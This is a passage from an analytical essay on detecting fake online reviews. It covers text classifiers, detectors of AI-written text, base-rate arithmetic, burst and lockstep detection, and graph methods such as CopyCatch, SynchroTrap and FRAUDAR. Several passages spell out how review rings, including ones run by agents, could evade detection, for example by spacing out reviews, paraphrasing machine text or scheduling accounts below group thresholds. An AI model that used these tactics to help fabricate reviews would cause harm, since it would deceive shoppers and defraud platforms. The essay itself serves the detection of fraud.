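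Two years later, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on Yelp reviews. They took about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants and treated the roughly 14% that Yelp's filter had hidden as fake. They then matched Ott's set-up as closely as they could, using only positive reviews of popular businesses and equal numbers of fake and honest ones. Accuracy was about 68%. Their version of the classifier scored 88.8% on Ott's original data, so the way they had built it did not explain the lower accuracy. When they trained it on the paid fakes and tested it on Yelp's hotel reviews, it did barely better than chance, with accuracy between 52% and 55%.

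To find out why, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word appears in fake and honest reviews. Let F(w) be the share of all the words in the fake reviews that are the word w, let N(w) be the same for the honest reviews, and let M(w) be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ F(w) log₂[F(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ N(w) log₂[N(w)/M(w)].

The measure of difference in word use is 0 if two groups of reviews use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. It was 0.274 for the paid fakes. For the positive Yelp reviews it was 0.125 for hotels and 0.105 for restaurants, so the suspected fakes on Yelp used much the same vocabulary as the other reviews. They overused a few words, including "us", "feel", "nice" and "deal", but many fakes may have contained none of these.

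Mukherjee and colleagues think the paid workers were bad at faking because they earned a dollar, knew little about the hotels and had no stake in the result, whereas somebody promoting a real business knows it and wants to be believed. That is plausible, but the labels, which come from Yelp's filter, could also explain part of the drop. Every mistake by the filter pushes a classifier's measured accuracy towards 50%, even if the real fakes have a distinctive style. The researchers defended the labels by showing that features of reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day, matched the filter's decisions 86% of the time. This shows that the filter is consistent, but not that the reviewers it caught were lying, because Yelp may have built the filter on behaviour.

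One of those behavioural features comes from text. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the similarity of each reviewer's two most similar reviews from 0 to 1. The score was at most 0.18 for 70% of ordinary reviewers and above 0.3 for 70% of those with filtered reviews. This measure is looser than Jindal and Liu's test for duplicates and catches people who reuse their own phrases. A language model told to vary its style can avoid this repetition too.

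There is even less reason to expect a deceptive style in text that no person wrote. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) note in their survey of this research, *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, that AI-written deception can evade detection methods based on the psychology of human liars. A person who invents a hotel stay has to imagine it, and the strain may show in the writing, whereas a language model produces true and false reviews by the same process.

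### First-hand detail

Liu and Poesio (2025), in *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs*, point out that language models, especially smaller ones, lack knowledge of what they are reviewing, which makes their fakes easier to recognise. To create harder training material for a detector, they gave a Llama model facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, and asked it to write fake reviews. Training on these reviews improved the detector's accuracy by 0.24% or 1.279%, depending on how they fed in the facts. The gains are too small to settle much, and they measure how well the detector learned, not how convincing the fakes were. But the facts were easy to supply, and a seller has even better ones.

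Any generator can take product facts, such as a kettle's capacity, from the product page, but the page doesn't include experience of use, such as how the lid feels after three months. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Yang of more than 6,000 Amazon reviews, which found that the AI-written ones tended to imitate the product description and say little about using the product. However, Yang sorted the reviews into human and AI by hand. If reviews were labelled as AI because they read like product descriptions, the labelling itself would have produced the finding.

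The bigger difficulty is that honest reviews often lack detail too. The 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews that Lerman and colleagues studied averaged 33 words. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) analysed a random sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. These averaged 30 words, and about a tenth had fewer than four. A review that says only "works fine" doesn't show that the customer owns the product. If a platform penalised missing detail, it would penalise honest customers who write short reviews and favour fake reviews with invented detail. Detailed fakes may already have an advantage without such a penalty. Max Spero, whose company Pangram Labs sells software for detecting AI text, told ABC News that some AI-written reviews had risen to the top of Amazon's review listings because they looked so detailed.

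Invented details can be wrong, which gives a platform something to check. If a review praises the thermostat on a kettle that has none, the writer probably never used it. *TADDLE* (2026) applies a similar idea to reviews of scientific papers. It splits each review into pieces of evidence and passes them to four specialised tools that look for defects such as made-up experimental details. This approach suits scientific reviews because they can be checked against the paper. A marketplace can check a product review against the product page and the order record, but it can't check a statement about the reviewer's kitchen.

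First-hand detail is the only signal in a review's text that depends on information a fraudster may lack. But refunded shoppers can get that information by using the product, and the car-detailing business in Singapore already had it. Checking such details should work best against outsiders, such as a ring hired to attack a competitor, because they have nobody at the target business to ask.

### Can anyone recognise machine-written text?

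The remaining signal is the style of machine-written text. A detector of such text is also a good detector of fake reviews if four premises hold: fake reviews are mostly machine-written, language models leave traces in their text, the traces persist from one model to the next, and honest reviewers seldom use AI.

There is little direct evidence on how many fakes are machine-written. McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025) describes a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services, which judged more than 10 million to be fake and more than 2 million to be partly or wholly AI-written. Even if all the AI-written reviews were fake, they would make up only about a fifth of the fakes. The share has probably grown since, and it must vary with the kind of fraud. Both Singapore operators used AI for their reviews, but a shopper writing one review in exchange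 for a refund may not bother.

Readers seem unable to spot the traces that models are supposed to leave in reviews. Meng and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, half from Amazon and half written by OpenAI's o1 model, which had detailed product information and instructions to imitate the habits of real reviewers. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fake ones, and more confident participants did no better.

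Seven language models took the same test and did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. They labelled nearly every review real, and Grok-3 labelled all of them real. Between them, the models caught about 9% of the fakes. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, detected about 1% of them.

People distrusted enthusiasm, so they tended to judge five-star reviews fake whether or not they were. The models tended to judge longer reviews real, so their accuracy rose with word count on real reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and fell with it on fake ones (−0.47). A ring could exploit both tendencies with a long review that makes a minor complaint.

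The test used only 25 fakes, all from a single model. The fakes were nearly twice as long on average as the real reviews, though with so few of each the difference could be chance. The seven models were general-purpose chatbots that classified the reviews without labelled examples to learn from. The study is good evidence that readers can't see the traces, but software trained for the purpose may still find them.

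Such software comes in two main kinds. One measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability p given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of n words is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity, because models favour likely words. In a 33-word review, a couple of odd words can change the score a good deal, so this method works less well on short reviews. The other kind of detector is a classifier that learns from labelled examples. Gambetti and Han (2023) built an early one for reviews in *Combat AI With AI*. They had an OpenAI model write fakes based on restaurant reviews by Yelp's elite members, then used the fakes to retrain an existing detector, which clearly outperformed other tools.

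Schäfer and colleagues have since assembled a much larger collection of 78,724 machine-written reviews in a wide range of tones. They took Google reviews written before 2018, when few people had access to a language model, summarised each in a sentence or two, and had six models write new reviews of 100 to 300 words from the summaries. They then trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, to tell these from the human originals. It achieved an F1 score of 99.98% on reviews held back from training. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score this high means the detector almost never flagged a human review or missed a machine-written one.

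Each machine-written review reported a real customer's experience, taken from the summary, so the detector can't have relied on the style of deception or on missing experience. It was recognising the style of a machine. Honest customers produce similar reviews when they give a chatbot the gist of their visit and post the result, and the detector would flag those reviews too.

Commercial detectors also do well on long texts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports tests on reviews of scientific papers, in which Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only 70%. Pangram flagged none of the human-written reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. Reviews of scientific papers are usually much longer than product reviews, so these figures are probably close to the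 best a marketplace could achieve.

Traces of AI writing are harder to see in reviews on real sites. Lerman and colleagues compared Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI released models or cut prices. They reasoned that any new AI-written fakes would mostly be among reviews without a verified purchase or experience. After those dates, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 of a star relative to verified ones. If AI-written reviews resemble one another, each company's unverified reviews should also have become more alike. The researchers represented the meaning of each review as a list of numbers and measured how close a company's reviews were to their average, but found no significant change. Perhaps too few reviews were AI-written to affect the measure, or perhaps the AI-written ones were as varied as the rest.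 The data also excluded reviews that Trustpilot had already recognised as fake and removed.

### New models, new subjects and paraphrasing

A detector may be used on reviews from models released after its training data was collected. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) argues that new models appear too quickly for anyone to collect sample reviews from all of them. It tests a detector designed for this problem on reviews by Gemini 2.0 Pro, a model absent from the detector's training data.

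Schäfer and colleagues ran a broader test, with three models that their detector had not been trained on: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 and Phi-4. The detector scored 99.94% on new Google reviews of 100 to 300 words and 99.37% on those of 20 to 100 words, and it did equally well on reviews of health apps. So the traces persisted for these models, even in fairly short texts. But the new reviews came from the same 50 prompt templates as the training data, and a real ring would write its own prompts. All the models are also at least a year behind the best ones of late 2026, and the test included no reviews under 20 words.

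The detector did much worse on RAID, a benchmark of machine-written text in several genres. Its F1 score was 30% on Reddit posts, 36% on news and 41% on film reviews. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the subject matter affects the detector more than the choice of model does. Their detailed results suggest something more complicated, but they take some decoding. The paper gives a macro-averaged F1 for each model's output, which is the mean of the F1 for the machine class and the F1 for the human class. If every text in a group is machine-written, a single mistake reduces the human F1 to zero, so the average can't exceed one half. The share r of texts that the detector labelled correctly then follows from the reported score M:

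r = M / (1 − M).

A score of 0.4998 therefore means the detector was right more than 99.9% of the time, although the paper at one point describes it as about half.

After this conversion, the results for film reviews look quite different. The detector caught all the reviews by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and 99.8% of those by the chat version of Mistral, but only 6% of those by the Mistral version without chat training and 5% of those by GPT-2. The low overall score on film reviews therefore comes largely from older models and models without chat training, while chatbot style carried over well from restaurant reviews to film reviews. The false alarms are more worrying, because the detector flagged about 12% of the human-written film reviews but almost none of the human-written Google reviews.

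Schäfer and colleagues also tested two kinds of disguise. They asked the model to revise some of its reviews twice to sound more human, and they ran others through software that paraphrased the text and added errors. The table uses the same conversion to compare detectors trained on different data, all tested on the Google reviews.

| Detector trained on | Plain AI reviews caught | Revised AI reviews caught | Paraphrased AI reviews caught | Human reviews wrongly flagged |
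|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google reviews, including disguised ones | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | almost none |
| Film reviews from RAID | 95% | 81% | 53% | 56% |
| Reddit posts from RAID | 97% | 90% | 75% | 82% |

The detector trained on these disguises caught every disguised review. The detectors trained on RAID scored the paraphrased reviews as more human than the reviews people wrote. A platform can avoid the worst of the false alarms by training a detector on its own reviews, but it can't train one on disguises that rings haven't invented yet.

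*PeerCheck* (2026) found something similar in scientific reviewing. It added language patterns from human-written reviews of papers to the instructions for several models, which made the models' reviews harder for five detection methods to spot. Studies also disagree on how AI-written reviews differ in style. According to Lerman and colleagues' survey, Gambetti and Han found them less linguistically complex than authentic ones. Schäfer and colleagues found that they had a richer vocabulary, with more distinct words and adjectives, although some of those measures rise with text length.

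### From machine-written to fake

The remaining premise, that honest reviewers seldom use AI, is the weakest. Amazon and Trustpilot allow customers to use it, and more than a billion people now have access to a chatbot. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many honest reviews are machine-written, but the number is unlikely to be close to zero.

The study of scientific reviewing found that detectors can't reliably distinguish human-written reviews polished by AI from fully AI-written ones, so a platform may be unable to excuse customers who used a chatbot only for polishing. The study compared each review with several that AI had written about the same paper. As expected, polished human reviews were less similar to these on average than fully AI-written ones were, but the two groups overlapped so much that many individual reviews could have belonged to either. *TADDLE* goes further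 and argues that where the rules allow AI assistance, knowing that a review is AI-written doesn't help readers decide whether to trust it.

Suppose that 11% of a million reviews are fake, and that 60% of the fake reviews and 20% of the honest ones are machine-written. The 11% is in line with a 2023 British government estimate, which Meng and colleagues cite, that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party e-commerce platforms is fake. The 60% and the 20% are guesses. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, which is about as good as GPTZero was on scientific reviews.

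| | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, machine-written | 66,000 | 62,700 |
| Fake, written by a person | 44,000 | 440 |
| Honest, machine-written | 178,000 | 169,100 |
| Honest, written by a person | 712,000 | 7,120 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 239,360 |

Of the 239,360 flagged reviews, 63,140 are fake, so precision is about 26%. Recall is 57%, because the detector misses nearly all the fakes that people wrote. If a platform deleted every flagged review, it would remove a fifth of its honest reviews.

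Improving the detector hardly helps, because even one that identified machine-written text perfectly would flag 66,000 fake reviews and 178,000 honest ones, for a precision of 27%. Precision depends mainly on how much more common machine-written text is among fakes than among honest reviews. If only 2% of honest reviews were machine-written, precision would be 71% with the original detector. If instead only 20% of fakes were machine-written, roughly the highest share consistent with the study of 73 million reviews, precision would be 11%, no better than picking reviews at random.

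On a site like Yelp, which requires reviewers to write their own text, a flag is evidence that the reviewer broke a rule. The site can act on it without deciding whether the experience was real.

Flags are also more useful when counted across a product's reviews than when used to judge reviews one at a time. Under the same assumptions, the detector flags about 20% of honest reviews, so a product with 50 new honest reviews should get about ten flags. If 40 of the 50 are flagged, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though each flag alone is weak evidence. A platform would need to know the normal rate for similar products, since some attract customers who use chatbots more, for instance because many write in a second language. Detectors that combine text with network data can use flags in much the same way.

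A ring can get a smaller share of its reviews flagged by mixing in human-written text. This costs only slightly more than having a model write everything. The larger Singapore operator already paid people to post his reviews, and asking them to rewrite each one in their own words first would have added little to the cost.

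## When reviews arrive: bursts and accounts acting in step

A ring can rewrite a review as often as it likes before posting it, but the platform records when the review arrives, and readers can usually see the date. A burst is a short period in which a product gets more reviews than its normal rate explains. It often comes with a sudden change in average rating, because the new reviews are much better or worse than the old ones. Both are visible on a single product's page. In lockstep behaviour, the same accounts act on the same targets within the same time windows, and seeing this requires comparing accounts across products. Eight accounts that all review a kettle in one week of March and a lamp in one week of June are in lockstep, even if neither product had a noticeable burst.

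### Campaigns and sales

Bursts of honest reviews are common. A discount, a newspaper article or the weeks after Christmas can bring a product more reviews than it normally gets in months, so a platform that penalized every burst would penalize honest sellers whose sales had risen.

When a product gets a burst of reviews, a platform can compare the extra reviews with the extra orders to help tell a sale from paid reviewing. Suppose one buyer in 50 normally leaves a review. A sale that brings 40 extra reviews should also bring about 2,000 extra orders, whereas 40 recruited shoppers add only 40 orders. The seller could hide the mismatch with sham orders, but would pay the marketplace's commission on each one. The platform can also check the ratings, because a sale attracts customers with roughly the usual range of opinions, while bought reviews are nearly all five stars. Ratings are a weaker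 clue if the seller has just improved the product.

Outside researchers can't see orders, so they have looked at who takes part in a burst. In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) assumed that the reviewers in a burst are either mostly fraudsters or mostly honest, because a successful television commercial brings in many honest customers at once and a paid campaign does the same with fraudsters.

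Their method splits a product's life into two-week bins and counts the reviews in each. It then turns the counts into a smooth curve by placing a small bell curve on every bin and adding them up:

f(x) = (1/h) Σ wᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here xᵢ is the position of bin i in the product's life, wᵢ is a weight that grows with the number of reviews in the bin, K is the bell curve, and h sets how smooth the result is. The method finds the peaks of the smoothed curve and discards any that contain a single review or fall in a bin with no more reviews than the product's average. It widens each remaining peak in both directions while the neighbouring bins stay above average, and treats all the reviews inside as one burst.

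The method then scores how suspicious each reviewer in the burst looks. The score is higher if their ratings differ from other people's, if their reviews repeat the same words, if many of their reviews fall in bursts, and if those reviews are close together in time. An algorithm then adjusts each reviewer's score according to the scores of others in the same bursts.

Fei and colleagues applied this to 210,761 Amazon reviews of software and found 10,251 bursts. Among the 4,465 reviewers in them who had written more than one review, the method labelled 508 as spammers and 794 as honest, and left the rest as mixed. Three employees of a shopping site then examined 50 of the labelled spammers and 50 of the reviewers labelled honest. On average, they judged 38 of the first group and one of the second to be spammers. The researchers had told the employees to look for unusual posting activity, among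 other things. The method looks for it too, so the employees' agreement with the method is weaker evidence than it seems.

In one of the bursts, seven reviews of a software product arrived between 28 September and 10 October 2007. Six of the seven reviewers had never made a verified purchase, and six had posted at least three reviews in a single day. Almost all of the product's good reviews came in that burst, and one-star reviews arrived gradually afterwards.

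Fei and colleagues considered a lack of verified purchases the most reliable clue they had, and used it as the starting guess for each reviewer. Recruited shoppers have since made it misleading because they buy what they review, so the method's starting guess would be that they are honest.

### What patience buys a ring

Suppose a product normally gets two reviews a day and its seller orders 40 fake ones. If honest reviews arrive independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the expected number. With F fake reviews, λ honest reviews a day and a campaign of T days, the fakes push the count above the expected number by

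z = F / √(λT)

standard deviations. If the fakes arrive over five days, the platform expects 10 honest reviews in that time, and the extra 40 stand about 12.6 standard deviations above that. If they arrive over 100 days, it expects 200, and the extra 40 stand about 2.8 above. Making the campaign 20 times as long has divided the signal by √20, or about 4.5.

By chance, only about three honest products in 1,000 would reach an excess of 2.8 in a given 100 days. But a threshold set there would still produce about 3,000 false alarms among a million honest products, and random variation would keep about half of the real campaigns below it.

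The assumption of a steady rate also flatters the detector. Demand changes with the season, the price and the competition, and these changes matter more over long periods, because they don't average out in the way that day-to-day chance does. If the honest rate itself typically varies by a fraction c, the formula becomes

z = F / √(λT + (cλT)²).

The table uses c = 0.2, an invented but modest figure.

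| | 40 fakes over 5 days | 40 fakes over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reviews expected | 10 | 200 |
| Excess in standard deviations, steady demand | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Excess in standard deviations, demand varying by 20% | 10.7 | 0.9 |

For this product, a ring that spreads out its reviews erases the burst and also shrinks the change in ratings. If honest reviews average 4.0 stars and every fake review gives five, the reviews posted during the short campaign average 4.8, and those posted during the long one average about 4.2.

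The result depends heavily on how many honest reviews the product gets. A product that gets one review every five days should get about 20 in 100 days. Adding 40 fakes in that time would put the total 6.7 standard deviations above the expected number, even allowing for demand that varies by 20%. To avoid standing out, the seller would have to buy fewer reviews or spread them over years. Many businesses that buy fake reviews are in this position, since restaurants with few reviews are more likely to cheat and the Amazon products in the Facebook groups were newer than their competitors. However, a product launched last week has no normal rate, so the platform has to estimate one from its orders or from similar products.

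### Accounts in lockstep

Even if a broker who serves many sellers slows down each campaign, using the same accounts for all of them can leave a pattern. Because honest people often review the same popular restaurants, *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016) links two accounts only if both post in bursts and some of their reviews of the same restaurant are close together in time.

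The idea of searching for groups of accounts that act at the same time comes largely from work at Facebook on detecting fraudulent Likes. Having many Likes makes a Page look popular, and people sell Likes much as brokers sell reviews. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) reasoned in *CopyCatch* that accounts are hard to get, so a seller of Likes has to use the same ones for many clients.

CopyCatch searches for at least n users and at least m Pages such that all the users Liked each Page within a window of a set length. Each Page has its own window. The search works as follows:

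1. Pick a Like at random and find the other users who Liked that Page at around the same time.
2. Look for other Pages that these users also Liked at around the same time as one another, until there are m Pages.
3. Shift each Page's window so that it takes in as many of the group's Likes as possible.
4. Replace Pages with others that fit the group better, and repeat from the third step until the group settles.

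Facebook ran the search from thousands of starting points at once. A looser version also catches users who match the group on most of the Pages but not all, so a fraudster can't avoid detection by having each account skip one of them.

Because the windows are separate, pausing between clients doesn't help. If a group of accounts serves four clients in January and a fifth in July, the five jobs still count together. Beutel and colleagues describe the effect as a rate limit on the group. Their example uses limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts can use them all on the first four Pages, because a match requires five. After that, only 19 accounts can Like each new Page within a week, which is fewer than three a day. With 100 clients, the fraudster can supply 5,824 Likes straight away, compared with 100,000 if there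 were no limit.

That calculation assumes a fraudster who uses as many accounts as possible on one Page before moving to the next. Varying which accounts serve which clients would allow more. Beutel and colleagues show that finding the best plan is a version of a graph theory problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that had no general solution. However, a fraudster needs only a plan that is good enough.

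Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and found that all 22 had produced their Likes by deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen involved malicious browser extensions that acted through real people's accounts, so the method worked even where the accounts were genuine. The investigation did not measure how many groups CopyCatch missed. In tests with attacks planted in artificial data, CopyCatch often missed groups that barely met its minimum size.

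A year later, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described SynchroTrap, which extends the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. The system records each action as a user, a time and a target or source, such as a Page or an internet address. Two users' actions match if they share the target or source and fall within, say, an hour of each other. SynchroTrap calculates the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of matches by their total number of actions, counting each matched pair as one action. If two accounts have ten actions each and six of them match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 10 − 6), or 0.43.

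SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Two accounts that never acted together can be in the same cluster if a third account resembles both. To avoid punishing honest users, Facebook acted only on large clusters. Its security team found that almost every account in clusters of more than 200 was malicious.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of them. Security staff checked random samples from each of the five uses they tested and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts in each were malicious.

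### Lockstep without human operators

Cao and colleagues suggest two reasons why fraudulent accounts act together. First, somebody has to run the accounts from a limited number of machines, which may be available only at certain hours. In one case, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded their photos from a handful of internet addresses over a week. Second, clients set deadlines.

Agents weaken the synchrony that comes from human labour. An agent can give every account its own waking hours with almost no extra effort, so accounts should rarely act together within the same hour. But review rings still have a limited number of internet addresses and machines, and their clients will not wait indefinitely for reviews.

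SynchroTrap's guarantee against attackers who spread out their actions is weak. Cao and colleagues prove that, if a week contains w matching windows, the number of accounts that can act on one target undetected is below the binomial coefficient C(w, ⌊w/2⌋). With 168 one-hour windows, that bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The real limit must be lower, but nobody had calculated it. In practice, any protection the system gives against a patient attacker comes from the expense and delay of spreading the actions out.

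Lockstep is also harder to find in reviews than in Likes. Recruited shoppers have to wait for a product to arrive before they review it, so their reviews may be days or weeks apart. A detector therefore needs wider time windows, in which honest customers' reviews coincide more often. The groups are also smaller. Forty fake reviews can change a product's rating, but 40 accounts is far below Facebook's threshold of 200. A marketplace can partly compensate by using information that a Like lacks. Beutel and colleagues suggest comparing the address each review came from and features of its wording, as well as its timing.

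Agents that automatically replace removed reviews could also create a new kind of synchrony, between removals and the reviews that replace them. Because the platform decides when removals happen, it could test for this by deleting suspected fakes from different products on random dates and checking whether new five-star reviews tend to follow. Honest customers have no reason to time their reviews this way. A ring can avoid the pattern by waiting a random time before replacing a review, but the client's rating stays lower in the meantime.

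### Do clients pay for speed?

If clients insist on quick results, a broker can't post reviews more slowly without losing business, so bursts survive as a signal. Sellers have good reason to hurry at a launch, when their product has no reviews and competes with others that have hundreds.

The evidence on how fast brokers deliver is thin and somewhat old. In 2014, Cao and colleagues pointed to jobs on the website Freelancer that asked for a set number of Facebook friends or Likes within a set number of days, and said that similar jobs asked for reviews. EcomCrew's single test order produced a review within days. But the Singapore businesses bought packages that arrived at intervals, so at least some clients accept a slower pace.

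The six-day median campaign in He and colleagues' data covers only the time sellers spent advertising for shoppers. The reviews came later and were more spread out, and the weekly number nearly doubled on average. If a product normally gets 14 reviews a week and demand is steady, a doubling is about 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. So even without agents, the typical campaign was already much less conspicuous than 40 fake reviews in five days, although some bursts may have been sharper than the average.

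A slow campaign gives the client less exposure if the platform deletes nothing. In the example with 40 fakes, the average fake is on the page for about 97 of the first 100 days in the five-day campaign, compared with about 50 in the 100-day campaign. But if the platform deletes the fast campaign's reviews after 53 days, the median delay on Amazon, and never notices the slow campaign, the two provide about the same exposure by day 100, and the slow campaign's reviews stay up after that. A seller who needs sales in the first month will still prefer a fast campaign, while one with an established product has little reason to. Burst detection should therefore keep working best against product launches and sellers in trouble.

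### Public traces of recruited shoppers

Amazon's private data would make recruited shoppers easier to study, but regulators and journalists usually can't get it. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) tried to find these shoppers using only public data. They looked for suspicious bursts of reviews and for coordinated groups of reviewers and products, then compared the results with campaigns they could observe independently in Facebook recruitment groups. Overgoor and Tosyali had also worked on He and colleagues' classifier of products that buy reviews.

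The method recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers the researchers had observed independently. Of the 100 bursts it ranked most suspicious, 87 were on products that also appeared in the recruitment groups. The sellers of the other 13 may have recruited elsewhere.

These are strong results for detecting recruits who buy the product and have real shopping histories, and they show that timing and shared targets still reveal such people when the verified-purchase label doesn't. How strong they are depends on how many ordinary reviewers the method also flags and how common recruiting was among the products it ranked, both of which the study's abstract omits. Finding 87 would be far more impressive in a random sample of everything on Amazon than in a pool where half the products had recruited.

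Overgoor and colleagues then applied the method to the 2023 Amazon review corpus, a large public collection. They estimate that about one in eight verified five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, lie within "high-evidence coordinated-recruitment structures". Some of these reviews are genuine, because honest customers also post during a campaign.

The difference between the two estimates is odd. If 80% of five-star reviews are verified, nearly half of the unverified ones must belong to these structures for the overall figure to approach 20%. Yet recruited shoppers nearly always buy the product, so their reviews should be verified. Older kinds of fake review, posted without a purchase, could explain some of the difference. So could Amazon's Vine programme, whose reviewers often receive new items and may review many of the same products at around the same time. If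 the method doesn't exclude Vine, it could mistake these legitimate reviewers for a ring. The estimate for verified reviews is safer to rely on.

The recruitment campaigns used to test the method relied on real people, and the corpus ends before agents could have run many accounts, so the study can't show how well the method would work on a ring of agents. But the method probably depends more on a limited supply of accounts than on human reviewers. He and colleagues argue that network traces are hard to hide because brokers in these markets draw on a limited pool of shoppers, so the same shoppers keep reviewing different sellers' products.

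A broker who uses agents to message shoppers and arrange refunds still draws on such a pool, so the traces should remain even if the broker spaces out the reviews. The traces would fade if agents made recruiting so easy that each shopper had to review only one or two products, or if a ring could create trusted accounts easily enough to use each one only once.

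## Groups of accounts that review the same products

If a broker has 50 accounts and 20 clients who each order 25 reviews, it needs 500 reviews, or ten from each account. The same accounts therefore appear together on the pages of unrelated products. In the reviewer-product graph, these accounts and products form a dense patch, with far more links among them than chance would produce. Two honest customers who buy the same kettle seldom review the same phone case, because they come from a pool of millions.

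The links in this graph don't record when reviews were posted or what they said. A broker therefore creates the same cluster of links whether an order is filled in a week or over a year, and rewriting the reviews doesn't change it. Writing reviews and spacing them out are the tasks software does most easily, so the cluster could remain a useful signal after those based on wording and timing stop working.

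### Reviewers who keep meeting

*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) finds such groups with frequent itemset mining, a method retailers use to discover which goods people buy together. It treats each product as a basket and its reviewers as the contents, then searches for every set of two or more reviewers who have all reviewed the same three or more products. In the example with the lamp and the kettle, Ann and Bob would form such a group because they share three products, but the honest campers, Dan and Eve, would not because they share only two.

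The search covered 109,518 Amazon reviews of manufactured products and produced 7,052 candidate groups. One group included three accounts that had each given five stars to the same three products, two music-recording programs and an aquarium screensaver, within four days in December 2004. They had reviewed nothing else. The nine reviews were worded differently, and each reviewer looked genuine on its own.

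Most of the candidate groups were probably innocent. Eight employees of two shopping sites judged 2,431 of them, and 62% were not spam according to the judges' average verdict. Innocent groups can form because people with similar tastes review the same products. Many customers, for example, have reviewed an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates using further evidence, such as how close together in time the members posted, how far their ratings differed from other people's and how many products they shared. Their method, GSRank, also raises a group's score if its members and the products they reviewed look suspicious in other groups, and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. It ranked a random spam group above a random innocent one 93% of the time. Classifiers that used only the language of the reviews did so 62% to 72% of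 the time. The judges had received a list of warning signs that overlapped with GSRank's evidence, which probably improved its result.

The search's inventors acknowledge that it has difficulty detecting a group that works together only once. A broker who reuses accounts can also keep them below the threshold of three shared products. Each product with 25 fake reviews has 300 pairs of accounts, so 20 products have 6,000. If no two accounts may review more than two of the same products, the broker needs at least 3,000 different pairs, which takes at least 78 accounts. A workable schedule may require somewhat more, but the broker might still need fewer than 100, compared with the original 50. Software could easily draw up this schedule, which would be tedious to do by hand.

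### Measuring the whole patch

A broker who rearranges the work in this way still has a small number of accounts posting a large number of reviews. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, measure that directly. They score any set S of accounts and products by

g(S) = f(S) / |S|,

where |S| is the number of accounts and products in the set and f(S) is its total suspiciousness:

f(S) = Σ aᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ.

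The first sum is over the accounts and products in the set, and aᵢ is how suspicious account or product i already is. The second sum is over the reviews that link those accounts to those products, and cᵢⱼ is the weight of account i's review of product j. In the simplest version, every aᵢ is 0 and every cᵢⱼ is 1, so the score is the number of these reviews divided by the number of accounts and products in the set.

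Ann, Bob and Cat, together with the lamp, kettle and scale, have eight links among six nodes, so they score 8/6, or 1.33. The campers' part of the graph scores 4/4, or 1, and the whole graph scores 13/12, or 1.08. The score depends on a group's size because it divides by the number of nodes. An account and the only product it has reviewed have the one link possible between them, but they score only 0.5.

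Hooi and colleagues recommend giving less weight to links with popular products. If product j has dⱼ reviews, each of them gets the weight

cᵢⱼ = 1 / log(dⱼ + 5).

A review of a product with 25 reviews has a weight of about 0.29, and a review of a product with 10,000 has a weight of about 0.11. The less-reviewed product gets more weight because two strangers are less likely to have both reviewed an obscure garlic press than a bestselling phone charger.

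Checking every possible set is hopeless, since even the 12 nodes of the example allow 4,096 of them. FRAUDAR takes a shortcut:

1. Start with all the accounts and products.
2. Remove the one that contributes least to the total suspiciousness.
3. Score what remains, and repeat until nothing is left.
4. Return the set that had the highest score along the way.

In the example, the algorithm removes Fay first because she has only one link, then the mug because nobody else reviewed it. The remaining ten nodes score 1.2, and six of them tie with two links each. If the algorithm removes Dan next, it soon removes the other campers and their products too, leaving the ring, which scores 1.33. If it removes Cat instead, it never scores the complete ring on its own, and the best score it finds is 1.2.

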